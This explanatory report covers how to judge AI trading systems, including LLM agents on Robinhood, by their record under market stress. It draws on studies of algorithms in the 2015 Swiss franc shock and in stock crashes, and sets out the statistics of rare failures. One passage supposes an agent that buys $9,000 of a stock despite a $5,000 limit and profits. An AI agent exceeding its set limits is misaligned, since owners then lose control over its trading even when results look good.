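# Judging AI trading systems by their track record under market stress

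## What does it mean to judge an AI trading system by its record under stress?

An AI trading system is software that chooses or executes orders in a financial market with little or no human approval of each order. Older systems follow rules a programmer wrote, while the newest leave the decision to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Occasionally prices move so fast that trading partly breaks down, and the people who own, regulate or entrust money to these systems want to know beforehand how the software will behave then. One way to judge is to look at what a system did the last few times this happened.

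### How an order goes through

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount of something. A market order trades at the best price available. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and stays open until somebody meets it. The open orders to buy (bids) and to sell (offers) make up the order book.

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives an example from the American brokerage Robinhood. A customer tells an AI agent, "Buy $200 of Ford stock." The agent looks up the price and sends a market order to the broker. Suppose the best offer is $10.00 and the best bid is $9.99. The broker passes the order to an exchange or a trading firm, somebody sells the customer 20 shares at $10.00, and the shares appear in the account.

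That somebody is very often a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. Market makers earn the gap between the two prices, here a cent a share, in return for the risk that the price falls while they hold the stock. They supply liquidity, which is the ease of trading a given amount quickly without moving the price much.

Liquidity matters more as orders get bigger. Suppose an investor wants to sell 10,000 Ford shares at once, and the order book holds bids for 2,000 at $9.99, 3,000 at $9.98 and 5,000 at $9.95. The sale brings in $99,670, close to the quoted price. If most market makers have cancelled their bids, leaving only 500 at $9.90, 1,500 at $9.60 and 8,000 at $9.00, the same sale brings in $91,350 and leaves the last traded price 10% below where it stood, even though nothing about Ford's business has changed.

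A fixed trading algorithm handles such situations by rule. For example, it might sell if the price drops 5% below what the owner paid, but never sell more than a tenth of the volume traded in the past minute. An engineer can read that rule and work out what the program will do at any price. Many professional systems use statistical models that are much harder to read, but a firm can still freeze one and rerun it on the same data.

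A large language model (LLM) agent works from instructions in ordinary language. The model receives the instruction along with prices, news and any other data its tools return, and produces the next step, which may be an order. The same instruction can lead to different orders on different runs. If the owner has written "be careful when the market looks bad", what counts as "bad" depends on the model, and the owner may not find out until the market worsens.

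### How much agents trade in 2026

In late May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives authorized agents access to outside data and services. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (Robinhood, 2026) reports that over 150,000 customers had opened an agent account by 29 September. That day, the company also announced agents built into its own app, which need no technical skill to set up. Roberts put the potential audience at all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers, but the company said only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let users connect agents.

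Robinhood announced that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform that often, but a tool use can be a price check or a look at the account balance as easily as an order. Across 150,000 accounts, the figure comes to about 200 uses per account per day, which fits software that polls prices much better than it fits retail investors' trading. Neither source gives a count of orders.

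The money involved is still small. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that agent trading now worked inside the app and that customers held over $250 million in agent accounts. That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, or roughly $1,700 per agent account on September's count. Tenev also said that use was accelerating.

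Some of these agents barely qualify as AI trading systems. In Robinhood's in-app version, the agent proposes trades and the customer approves each one, unless the customer turns that setting off. With approval on, the trading record reflects the customer's decisions as well as the agent's.

Professionals are mostly further behind, or more cautious. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, published on 20 November, St. Clair (2026) reported that traders' reasons were the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. A week later, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production, with little autonomy. One example is AlphaGPT, a system at the hedge fund manager Man Group. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals,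 it comes up with trading ideas, writes the code and runs backtests on past market data, all before anybody places an order.

Evidence on actual use in both traditional and crypto markets suggests that LLM agents that place their own orders are, for now, mainly a retail product with small sums behind them. Fixed algorithms, by contrast, have handled much of the trading in large stock markets for well over a decade. Some people expect agents to take on a larger role. A manager quoted in *AI could shrink trader roles* wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto analytics company Nansen, told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. Both the traders and Svanevik have a stake in what they predict, since the traders are forecasting the future of their own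 jobs and Svanevik's company serves the crypto market.

### Why a record under stress might matter, and why it might not

An AI trading system's record under stress matters because that is when the harm tends to occur. Robinhood (2026), in *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents*, suggests using an agent to buy stocks after a sharp fall and sell them when they recover. The account grows in ordinary months, when most falls reverse, but in a crash the agent may keep buying all the way down. A year of good ordinary months tells the owner almost nothing about how the agent would behave in a crash, because it never faced one. Safeguards can go untested in the same way. If an account never drops by more than 3%, nobody learns whether its 10% loss limit works. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may do poorly in some market conditions and may be "difficult to monitor or stop in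 real time". It also promises on the same page that a customer can disconnect an agent with one tap, which is true but helps only a customer who is awake and watching.

But there is little evidence to judge from, because severe episodes come years apart. A system with a rather high rate of failure could still get through a handful of them cleanly. Episodes also differ, so good conduct in a slide over several weeks may be a poor guide to conduct in a ten-minute collapse. The system changes too, and a developer may replace a model several times between crashes. Robinhood's agent accounts were about six months old at the end of November 2026, and the customer in the September demonstration could choose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. By the time a record is long enough to be informative, much of it may describe software that nobody runs any more, and customers will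 have lost money in the episodes that produced it.

### The parts of a stress record

A stress record lists every stress episode a system traded through, including those in which nothing went wrong, and what the system did in each. An evaluator needs four things to compile one.

An evaluator needs a criterion for stress, such as a fall of 4% or more in a broad share index within a day. The criterion should be based on market data and never on the system's own results, because an evaluator who looks only at days when an account lost heavily will find only failures. Letting the system's vendor pick the days is also unreliable, since the vendor might leave out every failure.

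The evaluator also needs to define what counts as a failure. It could be a drawdown (the fall in an account's value from its highest point to a later low) of more than 10% or the breach of a control.

The list of episodes has to be complete, and each episode counts once. A system that sends 40,000 orders during one bad afternoon has been through one episode, because the same shock caused all of them. An episode belongs on the list if the system was running when it began, even if the system stopped trading a minute later. Leaving it out would remove the decision to stop, the system's most telling one, from the record.

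Finally, every entry needs to identify the version of the system. For a fixed algorithm, that is the code and its settings, while for an LLM agent it is the model, the wording of the instructions, the tools and data feeds, the trading limits, and whether a person was approving orders. Much of this information probably exists already, since Robinhood tells customers that its support staff can review what they asked an agent to do and what it did. But the company also says it does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect, so an owner who wants a stress record for one may have to compile it alone.

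The evaluator must settle the criterion and the failure line before looking at any results. An invented system shows why. It traded through five bad days:

| Fall in the share index | Drawdown of the account |
|---|---|
| 3.1% | 12% |
| 3.4% | 2% |
| 4.2% | 4% |
| 5.0% | 3% |
| 6.3% | 11% |

Suppose stress means an index fall of at least 3%, failure means a drawdown above 10%, and the system failed in two of five stress episodes. If the stress threshold is raised to 4%, which is also reasonable, the same trades count as one failure in three episodes. If the failure threshold is also raised to 12%, they count as no failures in three.

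A seller who has seen the table can choose thresholds that show no failures and make a plausible case for each, while a critic can set the failure line at 2.5% and get four failures in five. This can happen without dishonesty, because an analyst who already knows the results will tend to find the convenient threshold more natural. An effective remedy is to write down both thresholds, date the document, and leave a copy with someone outside the firm before the first episode. Thresholds for past episodes are harder to protect this way, because everyone already knows roughly how those days went.

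### Four yardsticks

A failure line also presupposes an answer to the question of whose trouble counts. At least four yardsticks are in use, and they can disagree about the same afternoon:

- the owner's loss, meaning what happened to the money of whoever runs the system or has it run for them;
- the effect on the market, meaning whether the system's trading, or its absence, made prices move further or trading harder for others;
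- obedience to limits, meaning whether the system stayed within the loss limits, position sizes and other rules set for it;
- harm to customers, meaning what happened to people who relied on the firm behind the system, such as clients whose orders it was supposed to carry out.

Suppose a market-making firm's system has a rule to cancel all its bids and offers once prices swing beyond a certain range. A crash begins, and within a second the system has switched itself off. The firm loses almost nothing, but everyone else now faces the thin order book of the Ford example, where a seller of 10,000 shares gets $91,350 instead of the $99,670 on offer shortly before. If that seller is a client who counted on the firm to buy, the client has lost more than $8,000 because of a safeguard that worked as designed. Some automated traders did stop trading like this in past crashes, including the American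 "flash crash" of May 2010.

A system that kept quoting through the same crash might show the opposite pattern, losing its owner a lot of money and perhaps breaking a limit, but providing a real service to the market. A system can also make a profit while disobeying its instructions. If an agent told to hold no more than $5,000 of any stock buys $9,000 of one, and the price then rebounds, the owner makes money even though the control failed. An evaluator who looks only at the account balance will count that episode as a success.

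The owner and the customer of a retail agent are usually the same person, so two of the yardsticks become one. A separate account caps the loss at what the customer paid in, but an agent can lose all of that without breaking any rules, and Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer. Roberts notes that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

The effect on the market is the hardest of the four to judge from one system's record. An agent with $1,700 barely affects prices. Roberts raises the possibility that many agents might move into or out of the same asset together. Each account could then show a small, orderly, permitted sale while the combined sales made the price collapse. An evaluator needs data on the other accounts as well to judge that effect.

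## How have automated traders behaved in past market crises?

The owner of a trading system can see one account, while exchanges and trading platforms hold data on everyone's orders. A few of them have let researchers distinguish machine orders from human ones during a crisis. The best of these studies cover trading between 2008 and 2015. They assess whole classes of traders rather than single systems, and judge them mostly by their effect on the market.

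### The Swiss franc, 15 January 2015

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank capped the value of the franc by promising to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency so that a euro would never cost less than 1.20 francs. It dropped the cap without warning at 9:30 London time on 15 January 2015, four weeks after its governor had promised to enforce it with "the utmost determination". The price barely moved for 44 seconds. Then the franc rose by more than 30% within minutes, and for a few seconds at a time nobody on the main trading platform was bidding for euros.

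That platform, EBS, records whether each order came from a keyboard or a computer interface, and whether the computer traded for a bank or for another firm, such as a hedge fund. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2019) used these labels in *Judgment Day* to study trading from 5 to 23 January. The banks' algorithms mostly carried out clients' orders and hedged positions, while the other firms' algorithms traded for the firms' own profit.

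In every trade, the side whose limit order was waiting supplies liquidity, and the side that trades against it consumes liquidity. A group's net supply is its share of the volume as supplier minus its share as consumer. In trading between the euro and the franc, net supply in percentage points was:

| | 5–14 January | 15 January | 16–23 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders | +19.4 | +33.5 | +28.6 |
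| Bank algorithms | +12.1 | −1.6 | +12.0 |
| Other firms' algorithms | −31.5 | −31.9 | −40.6 |

The banks' algorithms stopped being net suppliers of liquidity, and human traders stepped in. The other firms' algorithms were heavy consumers of liquidity that day, but they had been equally heavy consumers the week before, so the common summary that "the algorithms withdrew" is true only of the banks' algorithms. When either kind of algorithm did supply liquidity, it charged more than people did. The typical gap between the trade price and the middle of the market had been the same for all three groups, but it roughly quadrupled for human suppliers and rose ninefold for the non-bank algorithms.

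In calm markets, fast traders help move a price to its new level after news. The non-bank algorithms also largely stopped doing this on the day of the announcement, which the table does not show. Breedon and colleagues used a model in which price changes and each group's net buying over five-minute periods depend on one another. They then estimated how much of the lasting price movement, as opposed to swings that soon reverse, came from each group's orders. The non-bank algorithms' share fell from 31.5% before the announcement to 0.9% on the day, while human traders' share rose from 4.4% to 69.2%. Bank algorithms accounted for 18% of the lasting movement but 91% of the day's volatility, which suggests that much of their trading moved the price without making it more accurate.

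Arbitrage gaps followed a similar pattern. Such a gap exists when a trader can turn euros into francs, francs into dollars and dollars back into euros, and end up with more euros. Algorithms normally close these gaps by trading on them. In a summary for the Bank of England's staff blog, Breedon, Chen and colleagues reported that gaps became 100 times more frequent on the day and 20 times larger on average. The figures in the 2019 paper imply an even larger rise in frequency, from 0.004% of the tenth-of-a-second intervals examined to 0.897%.

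The central bank complicates the comparison between people and machines because it came back into the market at about 9:53 with very large bids for euros, which EBS would have labelled as human. When Breedon and colleagues removed the trades that looked like the central bank's, human net supply on the day was still high, at 30.4 points. But the net supply of the banks' algorithms was now slightly positive, at 3.1 points, and its fall was no longer statistically significant. The better evidence against the algorithms comes from the 23 minutes before the central bank returned, when their net supply was −14.6 points and their trades accounted for over 79% of the franc's rise.

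Breedon and colleagues suspect that automatic hedging drove the purchases of francs at such prices. The large banks had sold their customers protection against a rising franc, and to cover themselves they had to buy francs as the price rose. Using regulatory data on the ten largest dealers, the researchers calculated that a 1% move in the exchange rate could have required about €4.5 billion of hedging. If hedging was the cause, the software worked as instructed and protected its owner while making the market worse for everyone else.

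Breedon and colleagues found little sign that the trouble spread to currency pairs without the franc, but cautioned that "it is difficult to draw general conclusions from one case study." They worried that algorithms, which already did about 60% of euro–franc trading, might continue to replace the people who had supplied the missing liquidity. More hopefully, they thought developers might learn from each crisis and their algorithms might stop reacting in such similar ways.

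### One falling stock, or many

Stock markets offer more events to study. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines sharp falls in 37 large French stocks during 2013. A designated market maker is a firm that has signed an agreement with the exchange to stay in the market in return for lower fees and small payments. On the Paris exchange, these firms were also high-frequency traders, whose software sends and cancels orders within fractions of a second. The exchange's data mark the orders sent under these agreements, and the French regulator's labels separate fast firms from slower ones.

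The researchers looked for moments when a price was trending down unusually fast compared with its recent volatility. They found 148, with an average fall of 1.35% in nine and a half minutes. In 121 of them, one stock fell alone or with very few others. The remaining 27 came on two days. On 17 April, 14 stocks fell when the French government announced new austerity measures, and on 3 September, 13 fell when the researchers found no news.

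In the isolated falls, the designated market makers bought while others sold, which was the purpose of their agreement. This cost those belonging to investment banks an average of about €2,800 per fall. On the two days when many stocks fell together, the market makers sold too. The specialist trading firms among them sold in the middle of the fall and the investment banks towards the end, while slower traders bought throughout. The market makers avoided losses on those days, largely at the slower traders' expense. Prices also overshot further, falling 0.78% below the level where they later settled, compared with 0.33% in the isolated falls.

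None of this necessarily broke the agreement, which required a market maker to quote on both sides for 95% of the trading day. A fall of nine and a half minutes lasts less than 2% of the day, so a firm could stop quoting for the whole fall and still comply. The incentive to stay was also weak. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the exchange paid roughly €25 to €30 per fall, about a hundredth of what the investment banks' market makers lost by buying in an isolated fall.

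An earlier American study, *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018), found the same reversal among firms with no agreement to keep. High-frequency traders supplied liquidity on average when prices jumped, but consumed it when several stocks jumped together. A co-author's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017), contains a version of the paper and describes the data, which cover 40 large stocks on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had identified 26 of the trading firms as high-frequency traders. The researchers divided the two years into ten-second intervals and kept the most extreme 0.1%, which left 45,200 price moves, about half of them upward.

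Across all of these moves, high-frequency traders supplied a net 243 shares per move. They supplied 1,296 when one stock moved alone, but consumed 549 per stock when two or more moved in the same ten seconds, which was the case for 57% of the sample. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two (0.43 × 1,296 − 0.57 × 549, allowing for rounding), so it doesn't represent how they traded in either case.

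The two studies reached similar findings from different kinds of events, so they support each other more than two studies of the same events would. Brogaard and colleagues studied price jumps within ten seconds in American stocks, while Bellia and colleagues studied price slides over several minutes in French ones. Bellia and colleagues also applied the American study's method to their own data and found that it picked out largely different events. Firms still switched sides under the same condition whether or not they had an agreement with the exchange, so the number of stocks involved seems to have mattered more than the agreement.

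Both research teams offer reasons why. A market maker can hope that a drop in one stock came from a single impatient seller and that the price will recover. When a dozen stocks drop, the sellers probably know something, and the market maker's losses on all of them add up. Sokolov estimated that, if prices moved badly against them, high-frequency traders as a group stood to lose $936 over the next ten seconds when one stock was jumping and over $5,000 when more than ten were. He thinks such exposure likely triggered the firms' risk controls. Larger price moves did not drive these traders away. They supplied 116 shares in the mildest quarter of the extreme moves and 546 in the most violent quarter.

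Two-thirds of the 45,200 American price moves happened between September and November 2008, so that evidence comes largely from one financial crisis. It also comes from Nasdaq, which handled only 30–40% of the trading in the sample stocks, and high-frequency traders could have behaved differently elsewhere. The French evidence on widespread falls comes from two days. Even when high-frequency traders consumed liquidity in the widespread moves, they consumed less than their usual response to price changes would have predicted.

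Researchers also disagree about how high-frequency traders behave on average. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting no more than a second and a half in 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010. By one of their measures, high-frequency traders made the crashes significantly worse, which contradicts Brogaard and colleagues, although they call the overall picture ambiguous. The same firms may amplify a fall in its first second and cushion it over ten seconds. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted similarly brief jumps and crashes in 100 American stocks and found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. They link these events to brief shortages of liquidity, but their data do not distinguish automated trading from human trading. The large count for 2021 can also mislead, since 492 of the events happened on a single day, 28 January, and 444 of those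 were in the shares of American Airlines.

Bellia and colleagues also looked at moments when selling was equally heavy but no sharp fall followed. The designated market makers were often selling then too. The main difference was that slower traders put much more money into buying. A market maker's software can therefore behave much the same way on two afternoons, with other traders' actions determining which one looks like a crisis.

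### Funds run by machine learning

There is much less evidence about funds that pick investments using machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data. These funds hold positions for days or months, so the main question is how much their investors gained or lost.

During the COVID-19 market crash of February and March 2020, European equity funds led by AI declined less in March than other actively managed equity funds, according to the consultancy Cerulli's *COVID-19 Strengthens the Case for Artificial Intelligence in Fund Management*. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that several AI-driven exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) bought and sold more than usual during the turmoil, which the IMF reads as a possible sign of herd-like selling. But heavier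 trading does not show that the funds were all selling the same things, and the IMF put the money in all such funds at less than $1 billion, too little to move large markets.

The third source is an index of hedge funds that largely let algorithms make their trading decisions. Kahn (2021), in *The ‘stonks’ market caught the A.I. algorithms off guard, too*, reported that the index, then made up of 16 funds, fell 3.38% in January 2021. That was its worst month since it began in 2010, so the funds as a group must have lost less in each month of the 2020 crash.

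January 2021 brought a different kind of shock. Small investors organising on Reddit drove up the shares of GameStop and other struggling companies, and professionals who had bet against those shares lost heavily. The American Airlines jumps came in the same week. The broad S&P 500 index lost only 1.11% over the month, so a stress criterion based on a large daily fall in such an index, like the earlier example of 4%, would have missed the worst month these funds ever had. The fund index is an average of 16 funds, most of which were flat or slightly down, while a few lost more than 10%.

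Each of these sources covers only one or two episodes, and none compares the funds' behaviour in crises with the care of the exchange studies. Academics who study AI funds tend to ask whether the funds earn more on average. A study by Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren, summarised by Swedroe, followed 15 AI-powered mutual funds from November 2017 to December 2019, so it ended just before the pandemic crash. Niang (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and hedge fund performance*, found that hedge funds using AI beat their conventional rivals over his whole sample and in shorter periods within it, but a fund with a good average return can still do very badly in a single week. None of this evidence on funds covers the market shocks of April 2025 or of 2026.

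### Why one failure rate is not enough

In each of the better studies, the same type of software behaved well in some conditions and badly in others. The banks' currency algorithms supplied liquidity in the week before the Swiss announcement, stopped on the day, and returned to their earlier level the week after. Market makers in Paris supported a stock that fell alone but sold when a dozen fell at once. The AI hedge funds did worse in a month when a few small stocks soared than in a worldwide crash.

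Suppose an evaluator counts it as a failure whenever the Paris market makers sell into a fall, and suppose, as a simplification, that they did so in all 27 falls on the two bad days and in none of the 121 isolated falls. Their failure rate is then 27 out of 148, or 18%. An exchange that relied on this figure would expect too many failures in isolated falls, where the rate was zero, and far too few in a market-wide crash, where the rate was 100% and the exchange most needs the market makers to stay. The figure also depends on the mix of events in 2013. It would be higher in a year with five bad days instead of two, even with the same software.

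A useful stress record therefore has to describe the kind of stress in each entry, including at least how many assets moved together, how fast they moved, whether there was news, and whether trading was still possible elsewhere. These categories should be fixed in advance, like the thresholds for stress and failure.

All of this evidence concerns older algorithms and machine-learning funds, and LLM agents have almost no comparable record. In October 2024 the IMF still described radically new investment strategies built on generative AI as "mostly speculative", and Robinhood's agent accounts date only from May 2026. The older studies do suggest what to look for. An agent told to sell everything after a 10% loss could act like the banks' hedging software, trading at any price because its instructions require it. An agent told to buy after sharp falls might act more like the slower traders in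 Paris, who bought while the market makers sold. An agent's behavior in a crisis could therefore depend on instructions its owner wrote months earlier. Once an evaluator has divided a short record by version and by kind of stress, many of the categories will contain one episode or none.

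## How much can a handful of failures tell?

Suppose an evaluator has a more useful record than any owner of an LLM agent has today: one version of a system traded through ten stress episodes of the same kind, and the evaluator defined failure in advance as a drawdown above 10%. Suppose also that the system has the same probability of failure in every episode, and that failing in one doesn't change the probability of failing in the next. Real records rarely meet these conditions, so ten real episodes usually provide less evidence than the ten in this example.

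### Ten episodes without a failure

If a system fails in any one episode with probability p, it gets through ten episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)^10. A system that fails in 10% of episodes therefore has a 35% chance of a clean record after ten, and a system that fails in 20% has an 11% chance.

The upper bound is the highest failure probability p compatible with the record at a stated confidence, here 95%. The evaluator finds it by raising p until a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. For n clean episodes, this means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten clean episodes, the bound is 26%.

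The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule popular among doctors in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication could use it to estimate how common that complication might still be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 cases. For ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

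The bound falls slowly as clean episodes accumulate. If stress episodes come twice a year, the wait is long:

| Clean episodes | Upper bound | Years at two a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 |
| 29 | 10% | about 15 |
| 59 | 5% | about 30 |
| 299 | 1% | about 150 |

An evaluator can shorten the wait by counting milder episodes as stress. If ten episodes a year qualify, collecting 59 takes about six years, but most will be mild, so the bound will apply mainly to mild episodes.

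The 95% means that a system with a failure probability above 26% would produce ten clean episodes less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the failure probability has a 95% chance of being below 26%. Nobody can calculate that chance without some view of the system from before the ten episodes. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and nothing can fall below it, so the interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. For ten clean episodes, such a program gives an upper limit of 31% instead of 26%.

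### One failure, and a rival with four

If a system fails once in ten episodes, the observed failure rate is 10%, and the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A system at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of failing at least once in ten episodes, and one at the upper end would have only a 2.5% chance of failing at most once. The record is therefore consistent with both a system that fails once in several hundred episodes and one that fails in almost every second episode.

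Suppose human traders with the same kind of account failed in four episodes out of ten, while the machine failed in one. Chance could easily produce that gap, as Fisher's exact test shows. The test assumes that the five failures are spread at random over the twenty entries in the two records. Of the 15,504 ways to spread them, 4,704 divide the failures at least as unevenly as four to one. That gives a p-value of 0.30, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

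If the true failure rates were 10% and 40%, the usual formula gives roughly 32 episodes per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 38 with a correction for small samples. At two episodes a year, collecting them would take at least 16 years.

The evaluator can learn a little more if the people and the machine traded through the same ten episodes. Only the episodes in which one failed and the other did not then help to tell them apart. In the best case for the machine, its one failure came in an episode where the people also failed, leaving three episodes in which only the people failed. But if the two were equally likely to fail, three such episodes would all favour the same side one time in four. More data on the people wouldn't settle the question either. Even if thousands of episodes had established that they fail 40% of the time, the machine's interval, which runs up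 to 45%, would include that figure.

Driverless cars show how much the number of events matters. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The relative gap is smaller than that between one failure and four. But over the roughly 50 million miles in the study, the taxis had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

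Waymo's figures for serious crashes are closer to the trading example. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta or Los Angeles through March 2026, which its table shows as a 100% reduction in both cities. Waymo estimates that a typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance in Atlanta, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of a clean record. In Los Angeles, a typical human driver would have had nearly eight, and the chance of such a fleet having none would have been less than one in a thousand. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when a worse system would probably have had more failures by then.

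Comparisons also go wrong when an evaluator estimates failure rates in different ways for different systems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three leads to incoherent comparisons because it covers only records without failures. An evaluator who uses it for clean records and the observed rate for all others will put the failure rate at 30% for a system with no failures in ten stress episodes, and at 10% for a system with one failure in ten.

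### Two hundred observations in ten episodes

A vendor might object that ten is the wrong number. If 20 accounts ran the same system through each of the ten episodes and none failed, the vendor could count 200 observations, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate.

The 20 accounts faced the same crash with the same software, so if one had failed, others probably would have too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per episode and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same episode. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the accounts always fail or survive together. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of observations is 200/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19. The bound is then about 15%, ten times the vendor's figure. With a correlation of 1,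 it is back at 26%.

Adding accounts to each episode hardly increases the effective sample size. Even with 2,000 accounts per episode, it is still just under 20, because it can never exceed the number of episodes divided by the correlation between accounts in the same episode.

For the same reason, a thousand trades on one crash day count as one episode. If the system wrongly treats a crash as a buying opportunity, it repeats that error a thousand times. The trades can show in detail how the system behaved that day, but they are still only one day of evidence about the next crash. The 27 widespread falls in French stocks, for example, all happened on two days.

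An evaluator can seldom measure the correlation. A single crash day has no other day to compare it with, and a record without failures has no variation in outcomes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the dependence as a second unknown, the probability that a system fails again right after a failure. For a trading record, it is safer to assume a high correlation within an episode unless there is evidence against it. Whole episodes can also be related. Two crashes in one month may have the same cause, and ten episodes related in this way provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

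### The size of a failure

A drawdown of 11% and one of 60% each add one to a failure count. Two hypothetical systems, each with a $100 million account, go through ten episodes. The first loses between $1 million and $4 million in each of nine episodes, $19 million in all, and $41 million in the tenth. The second loses $12 million in each of three episodes and $2 million in each of the other seven. The first has fewer failures, one against three, but has lost more, $60 million against $50 million. Which has the better record depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or adds up losses.

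Damage is harder to estimate because market losses tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Suppose a system loses at least $1 million in every stress episode, and the probability of losing more than $x million is 1/x^1.5. The average loss is then $3 million. Losses above $10 million happen in 3% of episodes but account for 32% of the average. Losses above $40 million happen about once in 250 episodes and account for 16%.

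Under these assumptions, a record of ten episodes has a 73% chance of containing no loss above $10 million. The average loss in such records is $2.1 million, almost a third below the true average. At two episodes a year, the owner would wait over a century on average for a loss above $40 million. To assess potential damage, an evaluator therefore has to look beyond the record, for instance at how much the system could lose if prices fell twice as far as they have before.

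Milder failures are more common, so an evaluator can learn from them sooner. Waymo publishes separate rates for crashes with any reported injury, 0.71 per million miles, and for crashes with a serious injury, about 0.01. An evaluator of trading systems could likewise record drawdowns of 5% as well as those above 10%. But the smaller drawdowns help predict large losses only if both have the same causes. For example, a system may handle ordinary market falls well but have no limit that works in an extreme one.

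The kind of failure matters as well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets a driverless car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that logs which record a failure without its type can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A kill switch, the control that stops a system's trading at once, can fail in the same two ways. If it stops trading needlessly, the owner misses a rebound, but if it fails to stop trading when it should, the owner can lose the whole account. The owner most needs to know which of these happened, and an entry that reads only "control failed" doesn't record it.

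### Whose record is it?

The example assumed one version of the system throughout. If the developer had replaced the underlying model after the sixth episode, the current version would have four clean episodes, and its upper bound would be 53%. The first six would belong to a different system, though possibly a very similar one.

Discarding the old record makes sense even though developers usually change software to improve it, because improvement is not guaranteed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how bad the new fault may be. They saw only one way to gain high confidence in a fix, which was to run the software for a long time without a failure. In an LLM agent, a new model may respond to the instruction "be careful when the market looks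 bad" quite differently from the old one, even if it does better on every published test.

They also point out that software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, which need not be extreme. A bridge that has held 40 tonnes will presumably hold 30, but a trading system that survived a 6% fall in the market may fail in a 4% fall, perhaps because a data feed goes down at the same moment.

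A trading system's results can change with the size of its positions, even if its code stays the same. In the Ford example, where the order book was thin, a clean record of selling 500 shares at a time would have been a poor guide to selling 10,000. Likewise, a record in large American stocks is a poor guide to trading a small cryptocurrency, which may have far fewer buyers in a crash.

Even a large record leaves far fewer cases in each group when an evaluator divides it up. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers 648 Waymo crashes across four cities and three software versions, an average of 54 per combination of city and version. Ten trading episodes divided into 12 groups would average less than one per group.

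The driverless-car data also show how hard it is to compare places. Dividing that study's crash counts by its mileage estimates gives about 3 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10 in Austin. But the study estimated each city's mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had driven through the end of 2025. Waymo was expanding quickly in Austin, so this method probably underestimated the mileage there and overstated the crash rate. Waymo's own figures show almost the same rate of injury crashes in Austin as in all its cities combined.

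### What earlier knowledge adds

So far the evaluator has used only the ten episodes. In practice, an owner may also have tested the system, read its code or seen similar systems at work. In Bayesian statistics, the evaluator first uses such knowledge to describe which failure probabilities seem plausible. The evaluator then updates this description, called the prior, with the record.

A common choice of prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It works roughly as if the evaluator had already seen a failures in a + b episodes. After n clean episodes, b becomes b + n and a stays as it was. For ten clean episodes, four priors give these results:

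| Prior | Average failure probability after the record | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every probability equally likely (a = b = 1) | 8.3% | 24% |
| Jeffreys, a standard "neutral" prior (a = b = 0.5) | 4.5% | 17% |
| As if 1 failure in 20 episodes | 3.3% | 10% |
| As if 2 failures in 10 episodes | 10% | 23% |

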